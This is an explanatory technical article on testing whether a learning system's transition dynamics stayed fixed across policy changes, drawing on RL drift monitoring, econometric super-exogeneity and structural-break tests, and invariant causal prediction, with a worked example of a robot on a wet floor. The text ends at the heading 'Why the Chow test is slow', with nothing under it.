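# Testing whether transition dynamics have stayed fixed when a system's policy changes

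## What is the test meant to tell apart?

A system that makes a series of decisions partly produces its own data. A warehouse robot records the floors it drove over, and a program that recommends treatments records the patients who took what it recommended. If the way the system decides changes, its records change too, even if floors and patients behave exactly as before. Engineers who compare records from before and after an update will therefore nearly always find a difference, which alone is not evidence that anything else has changed, such as a wheel wearing down or the roof starting to leak. Statistical tests for fixed transition dynamics look for these other changes by comparing what happened after the same action in the same situation, regardless of how often each situation came up.

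### One step in three factors

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The state s describes the situation at one moment, the action a is what the system does in it, and s′ is the state that follows. A policy π(a | s) is the rule, possibly random, that the system uses to pick an action from what it observes. The transition law P(s′ | s, a) is the distribution of the next state given the current state and action. A regime is one of the stretches of data being compared, such as a month, a site or a software version, and the label E marks each step's regime.

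By the chain rule of probability, the distribution of one recorded step in regime E splits into three factors:

P_E(s, a, s′) = P_E(s) · π_E(a | s) · P_E(s′ | s, a)

The three factors are how often the state occurs, how the policy acts there, and what follows. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds factors for the agent's observation and reward, but these three are enough here.

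A new policy changes the middle factor directly. It usually changes P_E(s) too, because every state after the first in an episode depends on earlier actions. It cannot change the third factor, provided that s contains everything that affects what happens next. A policy-induced shift is a change in only the first two factors, caused by the change in policy. An exogenous shift is a change in the third factor that the system's policy did not cause. An exogenous shift also changes P_E(s), since a robot that slips more often ends up in different places. A difference in the states visited is therefore compatible with either kind of shift, and only a test of the third factor can distinguish them.

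The invariance hypothesis is the claim that the third factor is the same in every regime. As a conditional independence it reads:

S′ ⟂ E | (S, A)

The hypothesis is that, once the state and action are known, knowing which regime a step came from does not help predict the next state. Regimes that share no states or actions cannot be compared. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give the general form, with an outcome Y in place of the next state and a set of predictors X in place of the state and action. The distribution of the predictors can differ between regimes, as *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) makes explicit, so the hypothesis is useful for a system whose policy keeps changing.

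The formula can be interpreted using a structural causal model, which is a list of assignments that each compute one variable from its direct causes and some random noise. The model's graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the version that Heinze-Deml and her co-authors use, the graph has no loops and the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out unrecorded common causes. For a single step, arrows run from S to A and from both S and A to S′. The regime label E has arrows into S and A, because regimes differ in which states the system visits and which actions it takes. The invariance hypothesis is that no arrow runs from E to S′.

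Deploying a new policy replaces the assignment for A and leaves the assignment for S′ unchanged. Each mechanism can change without changing the others, a property that economists and causal theorists call autonomy or modularity. If S and A are the only direct causes of S′, the conditional independence follows, because in such a model a variable is independent, given its direct causes, of everything it does not influence.

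### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose a robot records whether the floor under it is wet. When it moves fast, it slips with probability 0.05 on dry floor and 0.20 on wet floor. Under its old policy, 10% of its fast steps are on wet floor, so fast steps slip at an overall rate of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.065.

A new policy raises the wet share of fast steps to 50%, which can happen through either of the first two factors. Half the floor may always have been wet, with the old policy going fast on 90% of dry steps but only 10% of wet ones, and the new policy going fast on 90% of both. Or the robot may always have gone fast, and its new route crosses the loading bay more often. In both cases the slip rate on fast steps is now 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125, nearly double the old rate, even though the transition law has not changed.

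If the policy stays the same but the wet floor gets worse, so that the slip probability there doubles to 0.40, the overall rate becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085, a rise of under a third. The overall rate therefore rises much less when the floor changes than it did when only the policy changed. If the wet floor gets worse while a more cautious policy cuts the wet share to about 4.3%, the two effects offset each other and the overall rate stays the same.

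| Case | Wet share of fast steps | Slip probability, dry | Slip probability, wet | Overall slip rate | Mean squared error of a model fitted to the old law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, old law | 10% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.059 |
| New policy, old law | 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| Old policy, worse wet floor | 10% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.071 |
| Cautious policy, worse wet floor | 4.3% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 0.057 |

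The two columns of slip probabilities show the transition law, and they are the only columns in the table that separate the cases correctly. This works only if the robot records wetness. Otherwise, the new policy alone would look like a change in the transition law.

Real data give only counts, not those probabilities, so the comparison has to be a statistical test. A test starts from a null hypothesis, here the invariance hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true. The level is the allowed rate of false rejections, often 0.05, and the tester rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. A test with low power will often fail to reject whether or not anything has changed, so its failure to reject is only weak evidence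 that the dynamics have stayed fixed.

Suppose each regime contains 1,000 fast steps, the steps are independent, and the counts equal their expected values. A standard test of two proportions, applied to the overall slip rates, gives a p-value of about 0.000005 for the new policy (125 slips against 65 before) and about 0.09 for the worse floor (85 against 65). At the 0.05 level, the tester would flag the new policy but not the worse floor. Comparing only wet steps reverses these results. The new policy produces 100 slips in 500 wet steps, the same rate as the 20 in 100 before, and the slip rate on dry steps is also unchanged. The worse floor produces 40 slips in 100 wet steps against 20 in 100 before, with a p-value of about 0.002. With 100 wet steps on each side, this last comparison has power close to 0.88 to detect a true doubling from 0.20 to 0.40.

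### Why ordinary monitors mix the two cases up

The overall slip rate is a crude measure, and engineers who deploy learning systems mostly watch something more refined. Commonly, they train a model to predict the environment and raise an alarm when its forecasts go wrong. This relies on the assumption that a model that has learned the transition law will start to fail only when the law changes.

The average prediction error doesn't show whether the law has changed, as the last column of the table illustrates. Even a model that has the old law exactly right makes errors, because slips are random, and some states are harder to predict than others. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 on dry floor and 0.16 on wet floor. Sending the robot onto wet floor therefore raises the average error from 0.059 to 0.104, even though every forecast is still the best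 possible. When the wet floor gets more slippery, the forecasts there are wrong, and the error on a wet step rises to 0.28. But only one fast step in ten is wet, so the average rises only to 0.071. In the fourth case, the law has changed and the average error falls slightly.

This is a best case for the monitor. Real models also predict badly in regions where they had little training data, and a new policy is quite likely to visit those regions.

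Domberg and Schildbach (2025) give an incidental example in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*. They used DreamerV3, a learning agent that trains a predictive "world model" alongside its policy, and compared its forecasts over 16 steps with what then happened. In one task, a simulated robot arm picks up a ball and holds it at a target. In the unaltered simulation, the smoothed prediction error peaked at around 1.5 while the arm was fetching the ball, then fell to about 0.4 once the ball was in place. When the experimenters tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint to imitate an actuator defect, the error rose to about 1.0. Any threshold on this error low enough to catch the defect would also have flagged the ordinary fetch. The error in predicted reward did rise sharply with the defect, and the elbow's own velocity showed the largest mismatch,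 so a closer look could have found more. Domberg and Schildbach say that their method detects abnormal situations but cannot interpret them, though detection may be enough for an emergency stop. A follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), applies a threshold to the same kind of error and counts any previously unseen robot state as out of distribution, so by design it puts novelty and changed dynamics in the same category.

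A moving baseline helps with part of this. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, noticed that a world model's prediction loss also moves before any change in the environment, because the agent is still learning, so a fixed threshold gives false alarms. Yang therefore standardises each new loss value against a trailing window, giving z_t, and accumulates the excess in a running sum, S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 8, the alarm fired 200 to 1,000 frames after Yang doubled gravity in a simulated walking task, in each of three runs, with no earlier false alarm. This is a good result for the problem Yang set, but the rolling baseline separates abrupt change from slow change. A new policy that goes live overnight may well set off the alarm if it leads into states that are harder to predict. The baseline would also tend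 to absorb the effect of a wheel wearing down over months. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

Novelty detectors, which score how unusual the current inputs are compared with the training data, do even worse on the robot. If a detector scores pairs of state and action, its score will rise sharply when a new policy increases fast steps on wet floor from a tenth of the total to half. If the wet floor becomes more slippery under the old policy, the mix of floors and speeds stays the same, so the score stays flat, at least until the extra slips carry the robot somewhere new.

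Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, define sensory anomalies as those that change what the agent observes but not the environment's dynamics, and semantic anomalies as those that change the dynamics, P(S′ | S, A). Their detector, however, doesn't use actions. It extracts features from the time series of states and looks for outliers among them. It beat earlier detectors on benchmarks in which the experimenters disturb the environment. Those benchmarks don't measure how often it would react to a change of policy alone, though it would presumably react to a policy that changes how the states vary over time.

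A two-sample test on the full triples (s, a, s′) does not distinguish the robot's two cases. With enough data it rejects in both, since a change in any factor changes the product. The size of the discrepancy doesn't distinguish them either. Total variation distance measures the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For fast steps, it is 0.40 when only the policy changes and 0.02 when the wet floor gets worse, so the harmless change produces the larger distance.

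Falling performance is perhaps the most natural warning sign, but it is no better for identifying what changed. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms in a grid world and, after 250 episodes, altered one component at a time. Changing the transition dynamics lowered the mean success rate of one algorithm, DQN, from 0.96 to 0.80 and that of another, PPO, from 0.73 to 0.46. When the observations changed instead, DQN's success rate fell to 0.44 and PPO's rose slightly. The shaded bands around the combined scores are wide, with five runs per condition, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Even so, the size of a drop would not be enough to identify which component had changed.

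### Two uses of "distribution shift"

In the literature, "distribution shift" can refer to either of the robot's cases, though some authors use it for only one of them.

In offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from a fixed dataset that another policy collected, "distributional shift" mostly means the shift caused by changing the policy. Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to the change in visited states under the new policy and to maximising expected return. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) defines it as the gap between two distributions over states and actions, and doesn't mention the next state. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) places it between the policy that generated the data and the policy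 being trained, and *CoDrift* (2026) ties it to the regions that the old policy visited. Shift in this sense is unavoidable because, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, a policy that improves on the old one has to differ from it and so will visit different states.

"Harmless" in the robot example means only that the transition law is unchanged. A policy-induced shift can still do a lot of damage to performance. Levine and colleagues give a bound for a policy that imitates correct actions and errs with probability ε on the states in its training data. Even in an unchanged environment, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow like H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy makes more. If the policy also trains on the states it reaches itself, the number grows only like Hε.

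Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, define distribution shift more broadly, as any difference between training and test distributions. Their examples are tampered images in Atari games and teammates swapped mid-run, and they study how performance holds up over time, whatever the cause.

In their 2026 taxonomy, by contrast, Wibowo and colleagues define a distributional shift as a change in at least one of the mechanisms that generate a step: the initial state, the observations, the implementation of the policy, the transition dynamics or the reward. Differences that arise only because the policy is learning are, in their words, "not distributional shifts". If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, there is no shift, however much the scene varies, but changing the rule to two-cell moves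 is a shift. The definition excludes the coverage gap that the offline literature calls distribution shift. They apply the scheme where the experimenter knows what changed, and leave open how to identify an unknown source of shift from data. A test of the invariance hypothesis addresses the part of that problem that concerns the transition dynamics, P(s′ | s, a).

Wibowo and colleagues' categories don't map perfectly onto the distinction between policy-induced and exogenous shifts. If an engineer compresses a robot's neural network to fit a cheaper chip and its choices change slightly, they count that as a shift in the policy's implementation. For a test of the transition law, it is just another change in π, and the test should not reject. Motor noise is harder to classify. In a benchmark that adds random noise to each action after the policy has chosen it, they assign the noise to the transition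 dynamics, because a stands for the action before the noise. If the log stored the executed action instead, the same noise would belong to the policy factor, and the transition law would be unchanged. Whether a worn motor counts as a change in the transition law therefore depends in part on whether the system records actions before or after the motor acts on them.

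## What did economists learn from testing models across changes of policy?

Governments and central banks also shape the data used to study them. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever inflation rises, high rates will appear alongside high inflation in the data, and a different rule would produce a different pattern. Economists who fit an equation to such data want to know whether it will still hold after the policy changes. They developed definitions and tests for this decades before engineers began to deploy learning systems.

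### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained autonomy in 1944 with the example of a car on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure very accurately how top speed depends on throttle pressure, but the measured curve no longer holds if the road gets steeper or part of the engine changes. The physical laws that govern the engine are much more autonomous.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that many equations then in use for policy advice lacked autonomy, because what people do depends on what they expect the government to do. A small model in Lindé (1999), *Essays on the Effects of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, shows the mechanism. Let z be a policy variable, say a subsidy, which follows z_t = φz_{t−1} + v_t, where φ measures how long a change in the subsidy tends to last and v_t is random. Let x be investment, and suppose that investors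 respond equally to today's subsidy and to every future subsidy they expect, written zᵉ:

x_t = θ(z_t + zᵉ_{t+1} + zᵉ_{t+2} + …) + ε_t

The subsidy that investors expect j periods ahead is φʲz_t, so the sum in the brackets is z_t/(1 − φ), and

x_t = [θ/(1 − φ)] · z_t + ε_t

With θ = 0.1 and φ = 0.5, an economist who regresses investment on the subsidy will find a coefficient of 0.2. If the government then makes its subsidies longer-lasting, so that φ = 0.8, the coefficient rises to 0.5. The investors haven't changed, since θ is still 0.1, but the old equation now predicts less than half of the true response.

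In this case, the policy change altered the distribution of the outcome given the input. That makes it neither a policy-induced shift, which leaves that distribution fixed, nor an exogenous shift, which the policy doesn't cause. Something similar would happen in the robot example if warehouse workers learned that the robot's new software no longer brakes for them and began to keep out of its way. The same action in the same recorded state would then have different results, because the workers' expectations affect what happens next and the robot doesn't record them.

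### Super-exogeneity

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard gave the desired property a formal definition in 1983. Let y be the outcome and z the inputs, and split their joint distribution given the past:

P(y_t, z_t | past) = P(y_t | z_t, past; λ₁) · P(z_t | past; λ₂)

Here λ₁ stands for the parameters of the conditional model, which predicts the outcome from the inputs, and λ₂ for the parameters of the process that generates the inputs. The inputs are weakly exogenous if λ₁ alone determines the quantities of interest and if any value of λ₁ can go with any value of λ₂. An economist can then estimate the conditional model without modelling the inputs. Super-exogeneity adds a requirement about change:

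∂λ₁/∂λ₂ = 0 for every λ₂ in a class C of interventions

Under super-exogeneity, the parameters of the conditional model stay the same when the process that generates its inputs changes. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, point out that no relationship is invariant to every possible change, so the claim always refers to some class C of changes. If y is the next state and z is the current state and action, super-exogeneity means that the transition law stays fixed under every change of policy in C. The invariance hypothesis covers only the regimes in the data.

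The normal distribution gives a version that economists can test. Let m_t be the expected value of the input given the past, let β be the effect of the expected part of the input on the outcome, and let γ be the effect of the unexpected part. Leaving out lagged terms, the average outcome given the input is

c + γz_t + (β − γ)m_t

If β = γ, the last term vanishes, and the expected input doesn't help predict the outcome once the actual input is known. If they differ, a shift in the input process changes the outcome even for the same input. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.4, and a new policy raises the mean input from 0 to 2. The outcome at any given input then rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Engle and Hendry also require that γ and the error variance stay constant over time, and that the conditional parameters not respond to interventions in C.

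### Engle and Hendry's test

The test that Engle and Hendry published in 1993 looks for the term in m_t. It has four steps:

1. Fit a model of the inputs, using their own past and whatever is known about changes of policy.
2. Use this model to estimate how the mean and variance of the inputs moved over time, and where they shifted.
3. Fit the conditional model of the outcome given the inputs, with these estimates as extra predictors.
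4. Test whether the coefficients on the extra predictors are all zero. If they are not, reject super-exogeneity.

The procedure is a conditional independence test in which the extra predictors do the work of the regime label E.

The second step is difficult when nobody knows the dates of the shifts. Hendry and Santos automate it by adding a separate indicator for each observation to the input model, in batches small enough to estimate, and keeping the significant ones. They then add these indicators to the conditional model and use an F-test to check whether they are jointly significant. In their simulations of static settings, the false rejection rate was close to the stated level.

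Hendry and Santos also show that such tests mostly detect shifts in means. They simulated two variables for 100 periods, with each depending on the previous values of both, and changed the equations after period 75. In one experiment they changed every coefficient drastically but chose the new values to keep the long-run means the same. A Chow test, which checks whether a regression still fits after a given date, detected the change in fewer than 13% of 1,000 runs at the 1% significance level. In another experiment they changed only the intercepts, by five standard deviations of the noise, and the test detected the change almost every time. The results were similar when they modelled one variable given the other, even though that conditional relationship had changed in both experiments.

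This is because the first change alters only how the variables respond to deviations from their means. Those deviations are positive about as often as negative, so the old model's errors still average roughly zero. Similarly, if a robot's steering became too sensitive to both left and right, its average heading error might not change.

### Break tests with the wrong level

A test can also have the wrong level because the inputs have shifted. Hansen (1998), in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models*, found this problem in the standard tests for a break at an unknown date. The best known of them, SupF, computes an F-statistic for a break at each candidate date and takes the largest. The largest of many statistics tends to be big even when nothing has changed, so the tester compares it with a special table of critical values.

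Econometricians had derived those tables by assuming that the distribution of the regressors (the regression's inputs) stays the same. Hansen showed that the large-sample distribution of SupF and three related statistics changes when the regressors shift. Strictly, the tests therefore cannot make the distinction needed here, between a change in the conditional distribution and a change in the inputs.

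For example, if the robot rarely crosses wet floor before an update and often does afterwards, nearly all the evidence about wet steps comes from the later period. Splitting the data at any candidate date before the update then gives nearly the same comparison for wet steps, so the maximum doesn't behave as it would if the evidence were spread evenly, and the table no longer applies.

Hansen's solution is the fixed-regressor bootstrap. The tester keeps the recorded inputs, including any shifts, and replaces the outcomes with artificial ones that contain no break. In the version for unequal error variances, each artificial outcome is that period's residual from the fitted regression multiplied by a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The tester computes SupF on the artificial data and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial statistics that exceed the real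 one. Because every artificial dataset contains the same shift in the inputs, the shift alone no longer makes the real statistic look unusual. Hansen's theory allows for jumps and trends in the inputs, and he reports reasonable false-positive rates in small samples.

The difficulty comes from searching over dates. If the date of the change were known, the statistic would have an ordinary chi-squared distribution in large samples, according to Estima's *Fixed Regressor Bootstrap*, a page from a statistics software manual. Engineers usually know when they deployed a new policy, so testing only at that date mostly avoids the difficulty. But an exogenous shift, such as a wheel beginning to wear, can happen at any time, and searching for its date brings the difficulty back.

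In *Testing Parameter Stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan found that even with Hansen's bootstrap, the test is more likely to reject too often when the regressors are more persistent. Persistent regressors are normal in transition models, because a state such as a robot's position or battery charge changes little from one moment to the next. O'Reilly and Whelan kept the false rejection rate close to its intended level with a modified wild bootstrap, which builds artificial outcomes from the fitted equation and randomly rescaled residuals.

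### How often the tests miss a real change

By the 1990s, economists were puzzled that tests for super-exogeneity rarely found any sign of the Lucas critique, which most of them believed was important. Lindé (2001) suspected that the tests were at fault, so in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* he checked them on a simulated economy where he knew the critique applied.

In the 1999 thesis version, Lindé took a standard model of the business cycle, with households that look ahead, and added a rule by which the central bank sets money growth in response to inflation and output. He estimated the rule separately for three chairmen of the US Federal Reserve: Arthur Burns, Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan. Switching from one rule to another changed the simulated economy's volatility and correlations by a statistically significant amount in every case.

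Lindé then simulated 100 or 200 years of annual data, with an unexpected change of rule halfway through, and fitted one equation for money growth and another for the public's demand for money. He used an F-test to check each equation for a change in coefficients. An economist who detected a change in the first equation but not in the second would conclude that the critique does not apply, which is false in these simulations. Lindé ran a million simulations and repeated the exercise with an equation for consumption. The table shows the rate of false conclusions at the 5% level among the runs in which the test detected the change in the money growth rule.

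| Change of rule | Money demand, 100 years | Money demand, 200 years | Consumption, 100 years | Consumption, 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns to Volcker | 40% | 9% | 94% | 83% |
| Burns to Greenspan | under 1% | under 1% | 9% | 2% |
| Volcker to Burns | 93% | 82% | 96% | 93% |
| Volcker to Greenspan | 37% | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| Greenspan to Burns | 60% | 46% | 59% | 50% |
| Greenspan to Volcker | 85% | 79% | 85% | 83% |

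Lindé counts the test as adequate only if the miss rate is no higher than the significance level, so at the 5% level he requires at least 95% power, which is strict. Even by the more usual standard of 80% power, the test falls short in three quarters of the table's entries. The order of the regimes also matters. With 100 years of data, the money demand test nearly always detects a move from Burns to Greenspan but misses the reverse move more than half the time.

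Two features of Lindé's design probably contribute to these rates. His rules all have the same average money growth and differ mainly in how they respond to deviations from normal, which is the kind of change that Hendry and Santos found hard to detect. He also tested only whether coefficients changed, without adding Engle and Hendry's extra predictors, so his figures don't directly measure the power of their version of the test. But Hendry and Santos cite a 1996 claim by Psaradakis and Sola that this version also has relatively low power against the Lucas critique.

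The fitted equations were also only approximations. The exact money demand equation in Lindé's model includes investment and government spending, but he left both out, as he thought a practising economist might. He derives the exact equation from relationships that do not involve the coefficients of the policy rule, so the exact equation would apparently stay the same under all three chairmen. The shortened equation changes because the omitted variables move differently with the included ones under each rule. Lindé says the role of this misspecification deserves further study, but adds that nobody knows the true equation for a real economy either.

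Lubik and Surico (2006) largely agree with him in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, the closest thing to a published reply. They also found a small-sample bias, and traced much of the low power to the usual tests' assumption that the noise has the same variance before and after the change. In their simulated economy, as in the United States in the early 1980s, a change of monetary policy also made the economy less volatile, which hid the change in coefficients. Once they allowed for unequal variances, they found clear evidence for the critique in both simulated and actual US data.

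*An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a quantitative review of the earlier literature, however, concluded that support for the Lucas critique disappears once studies with doubtful specifications are excluded. Lindé's simulations give reason to doubt that the tests in the remaining studies had good power, which weakens that conclusion.

### From equations to learned models

The economists' reasoning applies almost unchanged to a learned transition model, but their linear equations are less suitable. Suppose the true law is y = z² plus noise, and a new policy moves the inputs from around 1 to around 3. The slope of the best straight line rises from about 2 to about 6, so a test for a change in slope will reject the hypothesis of no change even though the law is the same. *Testing for Structural Change in Time-Varying Nonparametric Regression Models* (Vogt, 2015) addresses this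 problem by estimating the whole regression curve without assuming its shape, and testing whether the curve stays the same over a given period. The test allows the distribution of the inputs to drift slowly, but a sudden change of policy is not covered, and estimating a curve of unknown shape takes more data than estimating a line.

Engineers who have a simulator can rerun their system, which economists cannot do with a real economy. They can change the dynamics by an amount that would worry them, change the policy at the same time, and count how often their test detects the change in dynamics, much as Lindé did.

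## How does invariant causal prediction apply to a transition model?

Economists usually start with an equation and check whether it still holds after a change of policy. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) instead search for sets of variables whose relationship with an outcome stays the same across regimes, and use those sets to infer which variables cause the outcome. A test of the transition law uses the same hypothesis and much of the same mathematics, but its purpose is to check whether the law has stayed fixed rather than to identify causes.

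### The algorithm and its guarantee

Take an outcome Y, some candidate predictors, and data from several regimes. For any set G of predictors, let H_G be the hypothesis that the distribution of Y given the predictors in G is the same in every regime. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Test H_G at level α for every set G, including the empty set and the full set.
2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
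3. Output Ĝ, the predictors that belong to all of the kept sets. If there are no kept sets, output the empty set.

If H_G is true for G*, the set of direct causes of Y, then with probability at least 1 − α, every predictor in the output is a direct cause of Y. In a structural causal model without hidden common causes, this assumption holds as long as no regime changes how Y is generated.

The proof is short. Since H_{G*} is true, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test does not reject it, G* is one of the kept sets. The intersection of the kept sets lies inside each of them, so it lies inside G*. Therefore

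P(Ĝ ⊆ G*) ≥ P(the test does not reject H_{G*}) ≥ 1 − α

Only the test of G* matters for this argument, so the tester needs no correction for the number of sets. But the guarantee doesn't cover missed causes. If all the regimes are identical, the empty set normally passes, and the output is empty. The method needs regimes with different inputs to reject the wrong sets.

In 100 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each, Peters and his co-authors found that invariant causal prediction wrongly included a variable in no more than about 5% of datasets, as intended. Each alternative they tried had an error rate of 40% or more in at least one setting.

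For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues offer two ways to test a set. The first uses the Chow test. For each regime, it fits a regression to all the other regimes, predicts Y in the regime left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each regime.

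### A given set instead of a search

In a transition model, Y is the next state and the predictors are the current state and action. The state and action come before the next state, so they can't be effects of it, and a well-chosen state contains everything else that matters. The tester therefore has little need to search for G*, because the full set (S, A) is already a candidate. Irrelevant coordinates in the set reduce power somewhat but don't invalidate the test.

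Invariant causal prediction assumes that the mechanism behind Y stays fixed, so rejecting a set of variables rules it out as the set of Y's causes. Someone testing a transition model doubts that assumption, so rejecting (S, A) is evidence that the mechanism has changed. This requires only one test, and the result is its p-value.

The output set is a poor substitute for that p-value, as the robot on the wet floor shows. We use only its fast steps, with wetness as the only predictor, so the sets to test are the empty set and {wetness}. For the empty set, the test compares the regimes' overall slip rates. For {wetness}, it compares the regimes' slip rates separately on wet and dry floor, then doubles the smaller p-value. Each regime has 1,000 fast steps unless the table gives another number, and all counts equal their expected values.

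| What changed | p-value, empty set | p-value, {wetness} | Output at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | empty |
| Policy only | 0.000005 | 1 | {wetness} |
| Wet floor worse | 0.09 | 0.004 | empty |
| Wet floor worse, 10,000 steps per regime | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | empty |
| Wet floor worse, more cautious policy | 1 | 0.025 | empty |

The output is empty when nothing has changed and in all three cases where the floor got worse. With 1,000 steps, the test lacks the power to reject the empty set. With 10,000, it rejects both sets, and the output is empty by convention. In the last row, the cautious policy exactly offsets the worse floor, so the empty set would pass no matter how much data the tester collected. Only the p-value for {wetness} separates the harmless cases from the others.

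The output can also be empty when predictors are closely related. Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied a nonlinear version of the method to national fertility rates, using continents as regimes. The test accepted three sets of predictors. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, while the other two contained infant mortality instead. The two rates are so highly correlated that either can often replace the other. Every accepted set contained a measure of child mortality, but the output was empty because the three sets had no variable in common.

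### When the test rejects every set

If the mechanism behind Y changes directly, the test should reject every set of predictors, given enough data, and the method then returns an empty set. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) consider this an advantage, because an empty set contains no false causes. But someone monitoring transition dynamics wants to detect the change, and the empty output alone doesn't show that one occurred.

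An engineer could also sound the alarm only when the test rejects every set. This rule has the right level, because if any set is invariant, sounding the alarm requires rejecting that set, which happens with probability at most α. But the rule has less power than testing (S, A) alone, and it would never sound the alarm in the last row of the table.

When the method rejects every set, researchers who use it to find causes tend to treat this as a sign of a bad model. Peters and his co-authors applied the method to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each had one gene deleted. If no set had a p-value above 0.1 for a target gene, they discarded the models and made no prediction for that gene.

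A test can reject every set of predictors even when the mechanism hasn't changed. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship can cause this, and so can a single bad measurement. Pfister and his co-authors simulated series of 200 observations and replaced one value of the outcome with an outlier. Once the outlier was large enough, the test rejected every set. A glitch in a robot's log could have the same effect, so it makes sense to rerun the test without the most extreme steps before concluding that the floor has changed.

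Peters and his co-authors also suggest a version that tolerates a few regimes in which something interfered with Y. With twelve monthly regimes and at most one suspect month, the tester runs the test on all twelve months and on each group of eleven, and rejects invariance only if all thirteen tests do. A faulty sensor in one month then causes no alarm. A permanent change that began in the last month would also pass, so the tester should check which groups passed. If only the group without the latest month passed, that month deserves attention.

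Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, define a predictor's p-value as the largest p-value of any set that excludes it. The predictors with p-values at most α are the same as the output of the original method, except when the test rejects every set. In that case, every predictor's p-value is at most α, so the output contains all predictors instead of none. Li and Goeman prefer this convention because only an accepted set without a predictor gives a reason to exclude that predictor. In the robot table, this convention would change the output in the fourth row to {wetness}, which is also the output for a harmless change of policy. Under either convention, the output set is not a usable signal that the dynamics have changed.

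Li and Goeman mainly aim to find more causes by relaxing the guarantee. In one simulated example with ten predictors and α = 0.2, the original method found a single cause. Their method also established, with 80% confidence, that a group of four predictors contained at least three causes, which was the true number. This could help an engineer who wants to know which inputs drive a coordinate of the next state, but it does not change the test of a set chosen in advance.

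### The test for one coordinate

A state usually has several coordinates, such as position, speed and battery charge. Take the robot's speed at the next step, v′, and collect the inputs in a list z = (1, s, a). Suppose the law is linear with normal noise:

v′ = z·β + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²)

The invariance hypothesis is that β and σ are the same in both regimes. With two known regimes, a test that Pfister and his co-authors propose works as follows:

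1. Regress v′ on z using the steps from both regimes, and take the residuals R.
2. Divide R by its length to get the scaled residuals, R̃ = R/‖R‖.
3. Within each regime, regress R̃ on z. This gives coefficients g₀ and g₁ and residual variances w₀ and w₁.
4. Compute T₁ = ‖g₀ − g₁‖ and T₂ = |w₀/w₁ − 1|.
5. Keep every recorded z, replace v′ with draws from a standard normal distribution, and repeat steps 1 to 4 many times.
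6. Let p₁ be the share of artificial values of T₁ that are at least as large as the real one, and define p₂ in the same way for T₂. The p-value is twice the smaller of the two, capped at 1.

Generating the artificial data requires no estimate of β or σ, because the regression in step 1 removes the part of v′ that depends on β and the division in step 2 removes σ. If the hypothesis is true, the scaled residuals depend only on the recorded inputs and on noise with a known distribution. As in Hansen's bootstrap, keeping the recorded inputs prevents a shift in them from distorting the level. With enough artificial datasets, the test has the right level at any sample size. In *seqICP.s*, Pfister and Peters describe an R function that tests one chosen set in this way and returns a p-value.

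The exact level depends on the noise being normal. Suppose the robot's speed usually follows the law perfectly but jumps by 10 units, up or down, in 1% of steps. The noise has variance 1, and 1,000 steps contain about ten jumps. If one regime happens to have 10 jumps and the other 13, the variance will be about 30% higher in the second, even though the dynamics haven't changed. The test would reject, because it assumes normal noise, which would produce a gap of more than about 14% in only one comparison in forty.

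T₁ adds up squared differences between coefficients, so the tester should put the inputs on a common scale first. The action also has to vary in ways that the state doesn't determine. If a controller always sets a = −k·s, the regression can't separate the effect of the action from that of the state within that regime.

For a state with d coordinates, the tester can run one test per coordinate and reject if any p-value is at most α/d. Separate tests miss a change in how the coordinates move together. For example, forward and sideways slips may once have been independent but now happen at the same time. The chain rule helps here:

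P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′₁ | s, a) · P(s′₂ | s, a, s′₁) · … · P(s′_d | s, a, s′₁, …, s′_{d−1})

If the tester adds the next-state coordinates already tested to z before each test, the d tests together cover the whole transition law.

### Why the Chow test is slow

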